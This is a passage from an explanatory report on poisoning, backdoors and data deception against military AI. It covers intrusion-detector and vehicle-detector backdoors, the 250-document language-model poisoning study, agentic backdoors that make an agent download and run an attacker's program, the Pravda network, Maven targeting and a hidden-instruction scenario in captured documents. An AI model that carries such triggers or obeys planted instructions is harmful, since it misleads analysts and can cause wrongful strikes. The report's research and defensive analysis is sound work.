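where the coefficient depends on which units are active. They grouped the records that the network had called harmless by these contributions. In the smaller group, all 3,233 records had the trigger value, compared with three of about 38,600 in the larger group. The researchers then set to zero the weights through which the time-to-live feature typically acted in the smaller group. Afterwards the network recognised 91% of attacks with the trigger, and its accuracy on ordinary traffic hardly changed. With a trigger made of two features, recognition rose from 0% to 90%.

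The method needs data that contain the trigger, so it can't help a buyer who has only the model. It also can't distinguish a backdoor from an accidental over-reliance on one feature, so an analyst has to judge which it is. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves and tested the method on a single simulated dataset.

### Poisoned pictures of military vehicles

A developer who does have the training data can look for poisoned pictures before training. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) studied this at TNO in the Netherlands in *AutoDetect*. They collected 1,456 public images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, and poisoned part of the training set by pasting in a colourful square patch and changing the labels to "military truck". They then trained two object detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10, on the partly poisoned set. The ranges in the table cover nine patch sizes,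 from 10 to 50 pixels wide. An F1 score of 100% would be perfect.

| Detector | Share of images poisoned | F1 score on clean images | Success rate of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | 94% | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77–86% | 17–29% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62–75% | 35–52% |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | 95% | – |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 88–92% | 5–10% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 80–86% | 17–39% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 65–77% | 37–50% |

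The backdoor worked about half the time at best, and only after the attacker had poisoned so much of the data that the detector became visibly worse. The poisoned detectors also often mistook clean images for military trucks, sometimes as often as they did images with the patch. Liezenga and colleagues therefore suspect that the wrong labels, rather than the patch, caused most of the errors. An ordinary test with correct labels would reveal the problem. The result counts against this attack more than against backdoors in object detectors, since TrojAI's test teams did plant working ones.

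The TNO team's defence uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder was trained on ordinary photographs, so it tends to rebuild an artificial patch badly. The software measures the error at every pixel, averages it over each window of 25 by 25 pixels, and finds the window with the highest average. If that average is higher than in, for example, 95% of the windows in a small set of clean images, the software flags the image. For the military images, 99 clean images were enough, few enough for people to check by hand.

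With patches 25 pixels wide, the AUC was 0.94 on the military images and 0.97 on two large public collections. An earlier method for locating patches reached 0.90 on the military images, but only 0.63 and 0.73 on the public ones. Several methods for spotting faults in factory products did no better than guessing on one of the public collections, probably because its photographs vary more than products on a production line do.

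Smaller patches escaped. A patch 10 pixels wide fills only 16% of a window. Suppose the average error is 0.10 on the patch and 0.02 elsewhere. The window's average is then

0.16 × 0.10 + 0.84 × 0.02 ≈ 0.033,

about a third of what it would be if the patch filled the window, and an unusual piece of scenery could easily exceed that. In the test on one public collection, the AUC for patches of this size was 0.50. Smaller windows helped only a little, raising it to 0.63. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches can poison a model effectively. Yet in their own experiments with YOLOv10 and 30% poisoning, the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate of all, at 39%.

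Such a scan can still save a lot of work. Suppose 100 of 10,000 training images contain a patch, and the software correctly classifies 95% of the patched images and 95% of the clean ones. It flags 95 patched images and 495 clean ones, and a person can check those 590 in an afternoon. But the researchers inserted all the patches digitally, and most of the vehicles were photographed from the ground. Nobody yet knows how well the method finds printed patches in drone footage.

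### What a clean scan is worth

A buyer can't tell just by looking at a finished model whether a scanner's warning about it is a false alarm. Suppose one in 100 models on offer has a backdoor, and a scanner flags 90% of the backdoored models and 10% of the clean ones. Out of 10,000 models, it passes 8,910 clean ones and 10 with backdoors, so a model that passes has about a 0.1% chance of having a backdoor, down from 1%. The scanner also flags 90 models with backdoors and 990 clean ones, so only about one in 12 flagged models has a backdoor. In TrojAI, where about half the models had backdoors, about 90% of the models flagged by the same scanner would have had one.

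This tenfold reduction in risk holds only for backdoors like the ones in the scanner's own tests. If the scanner does no better than guessing on an attacker's trigger, it passes 90% of the backdoored models, the same share as clean models, and a model that passes still has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor. A capable opponent can test versions of a model on public scanners and deliver one that passes. A buyer should therefore ask which kinds of model and trigger the scanner was tested on, and can't treat a pass as proof. Høyheim and colleagues cite theoretical work from 2022 arguing that no one can guarantee that a model is free of backdoors.

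A scan also covers only the weights as they were when it ran. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, altered running models in a computer's memory, after any pre-deployment inspection would have ended.

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a certification body or a red team (people authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses) test models before they go into critical systems. They also advise buyers to check where the data and the model came from, filter inputs during use, and watch for unusual behaviour. Filtering could stop a trigger that the scan missed, but filters can miss things too, such as the small patches in the TNO study. Monitoring may reveal a backdoor only after the enemy has used it.

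## The 250-document experiment on poisoning language models

Language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, learn mostly from pages that developers collect from the public web. Anyone can publish a web page, so an outsider can try to poison a model without breaking into anything. This matters to armed forces because they use commercial models too. The Pentagon, for example, is adopting them through its GenAI.mil platform, according to the trade site ExecutiveGov.

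Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of its training data, which for a large model means an enormous amount of text. The UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption together. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in every size of model tested.

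### Training 72 models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the developer adjusts the model's weights to make it better at predicting the next token. Later stages, together called post-training, teach the model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. In their main experiment, Souly and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data and did no post-training.

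The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, using about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing. The smallest model learned from about 12 billion tokens and the largest from about 260 billion. The researchers also trained separate versions of the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. For each of the eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they trained three models with 100 poisoned documents, three with 250 and three with 500, for a total of 72 models.

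Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, which was the word SUDO in angle brackets. The rest of the document was 400 to 900 random tokens, a jumble of word fragments and symbols from many languages. A model can predict such documents better if it learns to expect gibberish after the trigger.

To find out whether a model had learned this, the team had it continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is

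exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n),

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n tokens in the text. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Random text has a high perplexity because nobody can predict the next token. The researchers counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, since the text was then noticeably garbled.

None of the models reliably learned the backdoor from 100 documents. With 250, models of all four sizes did. According to graphs published by Anthropic, by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the others. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart. In one example, the 13-billion-weight model fluently continued the introduction to a medical paper, but wrote multilingual nonsense when the trigger followed the same introduction.

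### A constant number instead of a constant percentage

The poisoned documents were 1,680 tokens long on average, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. Their share of the training data was

420,000 / 12,000,000,000 = 0.0035%

for the smallest model and

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

for the largest. The largest model learned the backdoor although only about one token in 620,000 was poisoned.

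An earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, found that poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough for three of four attacks to survive post-training. If an attacker needed 0.1% at every model size, they would need about 7,100 documents of this length for the smallest model in the new experiment and 155,000 for the largest, so larger training sets would offer some protection. But if the attacker needs a constant number of documents, a larger training set gives them more places to put the same 250. The earlier study could not distinguish the two possibilities because it trained models of every size on the same amount of text.

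Souly and colleagues suggest that large models learn from fewer examples, which could make up for the greater dilution. This can't be the whole explanation, because the amount of clean text also mattered little when model size stayed the same. The 600-million-weight model began to produce gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether it was trained on half the standard amount of text, the standard amount or double. This is probably because ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so training on more of it does little to change how the model responds to the trigger.

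The team found the same pattern with another behaviour. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed.

A constant number is not enough to damage a model in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models predicted ordinary text when part of their training data was corrupted. The relative increase in perplexity was approximately

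C × εᵃ,

where ε is the corrupted share and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore still has to corrupt a substantial share of its data.

### Harder behaviours and larger models

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the backdoor's output because they could measure it without post-training, but it would do little harm in most uses. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiment did not involve stealing data and that even its largest model was much smaller than the leading ones. The backdoor might also disappear before the model is in use. When the team continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

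They did test a more harmful behaviour during fine-tuning, a short round of further training. They taught a Llama model with 8 billion weights to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse them otherwise. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the number of clean ones, which the team varied from 1,000 to 100,000. But this attack requires access to the fine-tuning data, which developers usually select themselves and keep private.

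Poisoning has also worked on a larger model. *Gaperon* (2025) trained a family of English-French models and deliberately put harmless triggers into the pretraining data for researchers to study. Each trigger was a sequence of three Latin words that made the model switch to French or German. Both triggers worked about 99% of the time in the version with 24 billion weights. However, each trigger had 25,600 examples, about 100 times as many as in the 250-document experiment, so this did not test whether the lower number would be enough. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) later found that removing one of the two backdoors also removed the other, so a defender might be able to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. This would be useful because the scanners from the TrojAI programme transfer poorly to large language models.

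*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) is the most demanding test so far. The team trained models with up to 4 billion weights and turned them into agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. The team poisoned only the pretraining data and kept all the post-training data clean.

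With 0.1% of the data poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests. It did so in 50.9% of single attempts. The trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a particular company's name, so a user could activate the backdoor by accident. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the 32-attempt rate was only 10.5%. The poisoned models almost never issued the command without a trigger, and they did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

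The attack became much weaker with fewer documents. The table shows the results for the rare string after all post-training, again within 32 attempts. Each figure comes from a single training run.

| Poisoned documents | 600 million weights | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | – | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| About 500,000 | – | – | 20.0% |

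250 documents also had no effect at any of the three sizes when the file path was the trigger, so the number that was enough for gibberish was not enough for this behaviour. The behaviour may be harder to learn, or post-training may have removed it. Hu and colleagues could hardly test these explanations separately, because a model doesn't work as an agent until post-training. The results also vary widely by chance. Three runs of the 4-billion-weight model with 500,000 documents gave results between 3.8% and 20.0%.

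The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for text posted as a public comment. They found comments on 3.4% of a sample of web pages. When they inserted their own text into stored copies of such pages, 71.9% of the insertions survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed a developer's quality filters. The chance for a page picked at random is

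0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13%. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. That is a lot for a person but feasible for automated software. The true number could be higher, since the team did not post anything on live websites, where moderators and spam filters would remove some of it.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, is behind the best-known reported attempt to influence language models through the web. According to ExecutiveGov's summary of a study from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the network made a coordinated effort to get AI models to repeat Russian propaganda. Heise's *Data Poison in LLMs* reports that the network aimed to get propaganda into the models' training data.

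ExecutiveGov also reports that the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found popular chatbots citing websites associated with the network. This is evidence that the material reaches users, but not that it altered a model. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question, copy the pages they find into the model's input, and cite them in the answer. They can cite a page the day it is published without any change to the model's weights.

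Researchers could test whether the network had altered a model's training by switching off web search and checking whether the model still repeated a false claim that had appeared only on the network's pages. They could also compare the model with a version trained before those pages existed, or look for the pages in the training data if the developer allowed it. Neither ExecutiveGov nor Heise reports a result of this kind. The remedy depends on whether the model found the claim through search or learned it in training, because a developer can block a website from search results within minutes but may have to retrain a model that has learned from it. Search could be the more urgent problem for a military system that reads outside reports while in use.

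The 250-document experiment tested a response to one rare trigger, whereas propaganda is meant to change answers to ordinary questions, on which the training data usually contains plenty of other text. This weakens Heise's suggestion that the result makes propaganda campaigns more threatening. Graf and colleagues tested something closer to propaganda. They planted text favouring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the model gave a higher probability to answers favouring the first. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, poisoning 0.1% of the data raised this rate from 52.5% to 71.5%. After clean post-training, the rate was 54.0% for the poisoned model and 51.3% for a clean one, so most of the effect had gone.

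In these experiments, post-training removed more of the effect in larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor worked better in larger models. A likely explanation is that post-training includes many ordinary questions and answers but never the trigger. Both studies used small models, so neither is good evidence about the leading ones.

### Poisoning as a covert operation

Some American military thinkers also see poisoning as an opportunity. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, which the Lieber Institute published on West Point's law-of-war site in June 2025, the Army lawyer Major Aaron Conti argued that the United States should secretly corrupt the data adversaries use to train military AI. He was giving his own view, not the Army's. One of his examples is a drone that misidentifies American vehicles because someone tampered with its training data.

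Conti's legal basis is Title 50 of the US Code, which covers secret operations to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad. The president has to approve each one in a written finding and notify Congress. Conti proposes that an intelligence agency lead the operation with technical help from the Pentagon, and cites the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound as a precedent for such cooperation. He thinks recruiting an engineer inside the adversary's programme would be the method most likely to succeed, but also the most difficult and riskiest.

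However, Title 50 can authorise an operation only under American law. It can't settle whether secretly sabotaging another country's systems in peacetime violates that country's sovereignty. Conti also says the law of armed conflict would not bind such an operation. He recommends following its principles anyway, so in his account this protection for civilians would be a matter of policy.

Those principles are hard to apply to poisoned data. Distinction means directing attacks only at military targets, but engineers may reuse poisoned vehicle pictures in a civilian system. Proportionality requires planners to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. If they poison a model in peacetime, they can't know where the adversary will use it years later, or what it will attack when it fails to recognise an American vehicle. A model that no longer identifies tanks correctly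 might mistake a bus for one. Conti acknowledges that misidentification could cause physical destruction, and proposes triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. Such triggers would limit the danger if they worked as intended, but the attacker can't test them on the adversary's finished model.

The 250-document result, published a few months after Conti's article, does little to solve an attacker's practical problems. Armies can keep their pictures of vehicles off the public web, as Ukraine does with its military data set. Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited mainly by access to training data, rather than by the number of documents they could insert. It also considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the defender can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the poisoned examples. Conti expects China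 and Russia to check their data and monitor their models for unusual behaviour.

Even with access, the effect would be unpredictable. Hu and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-weight model three times with the same share of poisoned data and the same kind of trigger, and got success rates between 24.4% and 83.5%. The backdoor in the Dutch experiment on pictures of military vehicles was also unreliable. Conti accepts that planners could only claim to make misidentification more likely. A commander could hardly send vehicles past an enemy drone on that basis.

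Conti also warns of retaliation. The United States is particularly exposed to it because its military relies partly on open-source, commercial and foreign data. If a sabotaged weapon killed civilians, the adversary could blame Washington, with some justification if it found evidence of the tampering. Conti concedes that such sabotage could reduce trust in AI systems worldwide, but considers it justified to protect American troops.

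He expects much of the benefit to come from making adversaries doubt their own systems, so that they hesitate or return to slower human decisions. But an adversary who doesn't know about the poisoning has no reason to doubt the model until it fails, and one who finds out can retrain it on clean data. It would therefore be difficult for the same operation to spread distrust and keep a backdoor secret for use in a war.

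## Maven Smart System and the data it depends on

Maven Smart System is the US military's main software for finding targets and planning strikes on them. It is a decision-support system, which means it gathers and ranks information for a commander, who makes the decision. An adversary can mislead it without poisoning a model's training text, by putting false information into the material the system processes during a war. Two American errors in 2026, the near-boarding of a Chinese ship and a missile strike on an Iranian school, illustrate what wrong information can do. There is no evidence that an adversary caused either of them.

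### From sensor feeds to a strike order

The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone video automatically. Google withdrew the following year after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry say the number has since grown considerably. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, lists radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and electronic communications among them. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* adds military databases and publicly available material, which might include social media posts that hint at where enemy forces are.

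Detectors search the imagery and draw a yellow box around each possible target on the user's screen. An analyst can confirm or reject the label. Far more imagery arrives than people could examine. An executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its satellite imagery. As with VEZHA in Ukraine, analysts may therefore never see a vehicle that the detectors miss.

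Once the user selects a target, the software proposes aircraft or other weapons in the area and compares their distance, fuel needs and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. This work used to take eight or nine separate systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

Users can also ask the system questions in plain English through a language model. During the Iran campaign the model was Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, is in a dispute with the Pentagon. One tool, Maven Threads, works on documents that users upload. Palantir has also demonstrated assistants that analyse detections from other AI systems and recommend what to do next.

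Accounts differ on how involved Claude was in choosing targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. Defense One describes it as a sophisticated interface that doesn't recommend targets directly, and CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026), based on sources at a military exercise in Morocco, also describes it as the link between Maven and its users. Misleading Claude would distort a briefing if it only answers questions, but the same attack could move a site up or down the target list if it also ranks targets.

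Defense One, drawing on The Economist's Shashank Joshi, outlines the steps to approving targets. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a separate list of places not to strike, such as schools. A specialist matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. Planners turn the database into a war plan, which operations staff use to write orders for units. Pentagon policy requires humans to select every target. Maven speeds up at least some of these steps, but the later ones still depend on the database being correct.

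### Scale of use in the Iran campaign

CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026, and calls this ten times what was possible before. Klare cites a White House count, dated 8 April, of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, November 2026) gives 13,000 for the one-month mark. None of these figures separates targets that Maven's detectors found from those that analysts had listed years earlier, so they measure the size of the campaign better than they measure Maven's contribution.

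A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but this is not the time anyone had to review a target. Staff work in parallel and can prepare targets before a war begins. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has used Maven in exercises with a targeting cell of about 20 people, which matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people worked around the clock on 1,000 targets, the staff time available for each would be

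20 × 1,440 minutes / 1,000 ≈ 29 minutes.

For 2,000 people it would be 48 hours. No public figure exists for how many people reviewed the targets in Iran, but the comparison shows that a smaller staff can leave less time for checking even if the software makes no mistakes.

### False data without a break-in

An adversary controls much of what Maven's sensors pick up. An image of a dummy missile launcher is genuine, but a detector may mistake the dummy for a real launcher and put a yellow box around it. Armies in Ukraine use decoys against individual drones, but a false detection in Maven can spread to everyone who shares the map. A former Maven technology chief said that language models can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections. An adversary who parks dummies in the same wood every Thursday could therefore create a false pattern for the model to find.

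Adding a false signal makes the dummy more convincing. A transmitter beside it could imitate an air-defence radar, so that two kinds of sensor seem to confirm each other. Suppose a site has a 10% chance of holding a launcher, or odds of 1 to 9, and each report is nine times as likely if the launcher is there. One report raises the odds to

1/9 × 9 = 1, or a 50% chance,

and a second, independent report raises them to

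1 × 9 = 9, or 90%.

But if every dummy has a transmitter and every real launcher transmits too, the second report is equally likely in both cases, and the chance that the launcher is real stays at 50%. An analyst who treats the reports as independent will be much too confident. Public descriptions of Maven don't explain whether the software accounts for this kind of dependence between sources.

Open-source material takes even less effort to falsify. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* warns of synthetic images, forged documents and disinformation at scale, and points out that a decision-support system becomes more useful but also more exposed as it takes in more data. Five accounts that repost one forged photograph can look like five independent sources. An adversary may plant false material to hide a real target, make the attacker waste missiles or provoke a strike on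 civilians. Even an adversary who intends only to fool a targeting system could cause civilian harm or escalation.

Staff can delete such false data as soon as they find it, without retraining a model, but by then a missile may already have been launched.

### Instructions hidden in documents

Prompt injection is the hiding of text in a document so that a language model reading it follows the text as an instruction. The developer's instructions, the user's question and the document all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to give priority to the instructions and the question, but a model can sometimes follow a passage in the document instead.

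Suppose an analyst uploads 40 captured documents and asks a model to list the air-defence sites they mention. One document contains an instruction to leave out a particular site. If the model follows it, the analyst gets a fluent, mostly correct list with that site missing. The analyst may not notice the instruction even after opening the document, particularly if they can't read the language. Requiring the model to cite a source for every site would help expose invented sites, but it wouldn't reveal the omission.

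The possible damage also depends on what the model can do besides write answers. Palantir's documentation, as quoted by CSIS, describes assistants equipped with "enterprise-specific information and tools". If such an assistant can run searches or pass recommendations to other software, injected text could affect those searches and recommendations too. Requiring a person to confirm each action limits this risk if that person can see what led to the action.

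There appears to be no public measurement of how often prompt injection succeeds against Maven, and no public report of anyone having tried it in war. A success rate from a different product would be a poor substitute, because the result depends on the model, its safeguards and the number of attempts. Even a low rate can be enough for an attacker who tries often. If a passage works once in 100 attempts and reaches the model in 200 separate documents, the chance of at least one success is

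1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

This assumes that the attempts are independent. The attacker also leaves about 198 failed attempts that the defender could discover, and a success in the wrong document may be useless.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese vessel in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN first reported the incident on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* summarises what four people told CNN: armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the intelligence more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

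An analyst at Special Operations Command had given the chatbot classified signals intelligence and open-source information, including details of the ship's manifest. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that the report was formatted like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate. They could not tell from its appearance that the central claim came from a chatbot.

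CNN could not determine what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, so the episode can't be counted as a failure of Maven. The distinction may not matter much for reliability, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. The Pentagon and the command that supplied the intelligence did not answer CNN's questions, and Central Command did not immediately reply, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). No findings from an official investigation appear to be public.

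By these accounts, the chatbot drew a false conclusion on its own. A forged manifest could have led to the same report and been harder to catch, because officials found the error by checking the underlying intelligence, where the forgery would have supported the claim. They also had time to check, because a ship takes a while to intercept.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children. The New York Times reported on 11 March that a preliminary US military investigation had found American forces responsible. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, 2026) reported the same from two sources of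 its own. Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated information that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied.

The school building once belonged to the naval base beside it. Satellite images show a single compound in 2013, then a dividing fence and a separate school entrance by 2016. In December 2025, dozens of people were in the courtyard, apparently playing. TRT World's *One of the most devastating military errors*, which summarises the New York Times investigation, mentions bright blue and pink walls and sports fields painted on the asphalt.

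An analyst noticed the changes in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises. But the analyst recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its database entry.

According to a July CNN report relayed in Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, the targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date and needed review. Three sources said senior commanders approved some of the strikes anyway, and two of those sources gave "expediency" as the reason. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that much of the intelligence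 for the first targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, which left fixed sites like the school largely unverified.

The Pentagon has not released its full investigation. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* gives Bloomberg's account of the findings, which include the outdated intelligence, the wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. The evidence on AI's role is mixed. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* blames human error but says AI tools almost certainly helped with tracking, modelling or weapon selection. Klare writes that the school was on an AI-generated target list, but no published evidence shows that a model chose it or mistook it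 for a military building.

Nobody has suggested that Iran planted the false record, which was accurate when American analysts first made it. But an enemy could exploit such records without forging anything. If it knows that entries for fixed sites go unchecked for years, it can move a headquarters out of a listed building and let the attacker waste missiles on whoever or whatever is there now.

### How software can help reviewers

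Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. An attacker also has a legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, as Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) points out. A reviewer can catch corrupted data only by comparing it with something the corruption has not reached. The picture is enough to show that a yellow box surrounds empty sand, but a dummy launcher looks correct in the picture, so the reviewer needs other evidence, such as a heat reading.

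Extra reviewers help only if they use different evidence. If three reviewers independently miss a wrong record half the time, all three will miss it 12.5% of the time (0.5³). If all three only check that the coordinates match the same outdated database, they will miss it every time.

Software can give reviewers more time and more evidence. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Maven also shows civilian populations on the same screen as the targets. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, but gives no error rates.

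*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, describes a raid in which a detector found someone hiding in bushes whom nobody watching the video had noticed. One member of the Maven team claimed that better AI would have saved the ten civilians killed by an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021. Another claimed that an algorithm would never have fired the shot in a friendly-fire incident he witnessed. Nobody can test these two claims, but in the raid the model did catch something people had missed.

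Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare target records with public sources such as Google Maps and send conflicts to a person. Suppose a database holds 3,000 fixed sites, of which 60 are wrongly classified, and the comparison flags 80% of the wrong records and 5% of the correct ones. Reviewers would then have to examine

0.80 × 60 + 0.05 × 2,940 = 195 records.

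At half an hour each, this is about 98 hours of work, or just over one working day for ten people and 12 for one person. Central Command had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, according to CNN, though it later restored a few posts. The comparison would also create a new target for deception, because an enemy could falsely mark hundreds of military buildings as schools on public maps and create more conflicts than the reviewers could check.

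CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is optimistic about decision-support systems in general. It concludes from two case studies, on resupplying artillery with ammunition and planning daily air sorties, that such software could make the work faster while maintaining quality and human judgement. The case studies examine possible uses, however, and do not show how often reviewers notice false data.

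### How speed can weaken review

The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer without checking it. Nilza Amaral of the British think tank Chatham House, quoted by Klare, fears that approval could become a formality. One officer in Manson's book described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." In an early deployment in Somalia, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong, according to Kraus. The models have improved, and an officer may accept many labels in a row because they are correct. But someone who has just accepted 50 correct labels is probably less alert to a false one, and an adversary needs only one false label to be accepted.

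At the exercise in Morocco, a lieutenant colonel told CBS News that a decision that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier took three minutes, with a person still approving the target. Some of the time saved was presumably spent moving data between systems, and cutting that does no harm. The rest may have given someone a chance to ask how old an image was. Defense One concludes from Minab that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate it. CNN's July report complicates that conclusion, because warnings about old records were available and commanders chose not to act on them. A rule blocking strikes on flagged records until someone checks a recent image would have addressed that failure directly. Target vetting, in which analysts check the underlying intelligence, is currently optional, and The Decoder reports that it is still unclear whether Central Command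 used it.

Faster targeting can also increase the number of mistakes even if the error rate falls. A military that strikes 100 targets a day with a 3% error rate makes three mistakes a day, but if better software cuts the rate to 1% and commanders strike 1,000 targets a day, it makes ten. Shabibi (2026) argues in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence that Maven has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in deaths alone can't show whether the software or the number of strikes is responsible.

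A source familiar with current policy told CNN there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire. The three-minute decision in Morocco shows how fast the process has become, but not how many false targets the same staff would have approved. The military could measure how well review works by planting false records, staged scenes and forged documents in an exercise and counting how many pass.

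## The Pentagon, Anthropic and the supplier as a possible saboteur

The company that trains a model has a better chance to tamper with it than any outsider. In 2026 the Pentagon claimed that Anthropic, whose language model Claude lets users put questions to Maven, posed this danger. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow two uses of Claude. The court papers in the dispute describe in unusual detail what a supplier can do to a model after delivering it. The courts found no evidence that Anthropic had sabotaged Claude.

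### The demand and the refusal

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The contract terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon did not regard these terms as a security risk at the time. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

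The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon, which the court papers call the Department of War, demanded permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible.

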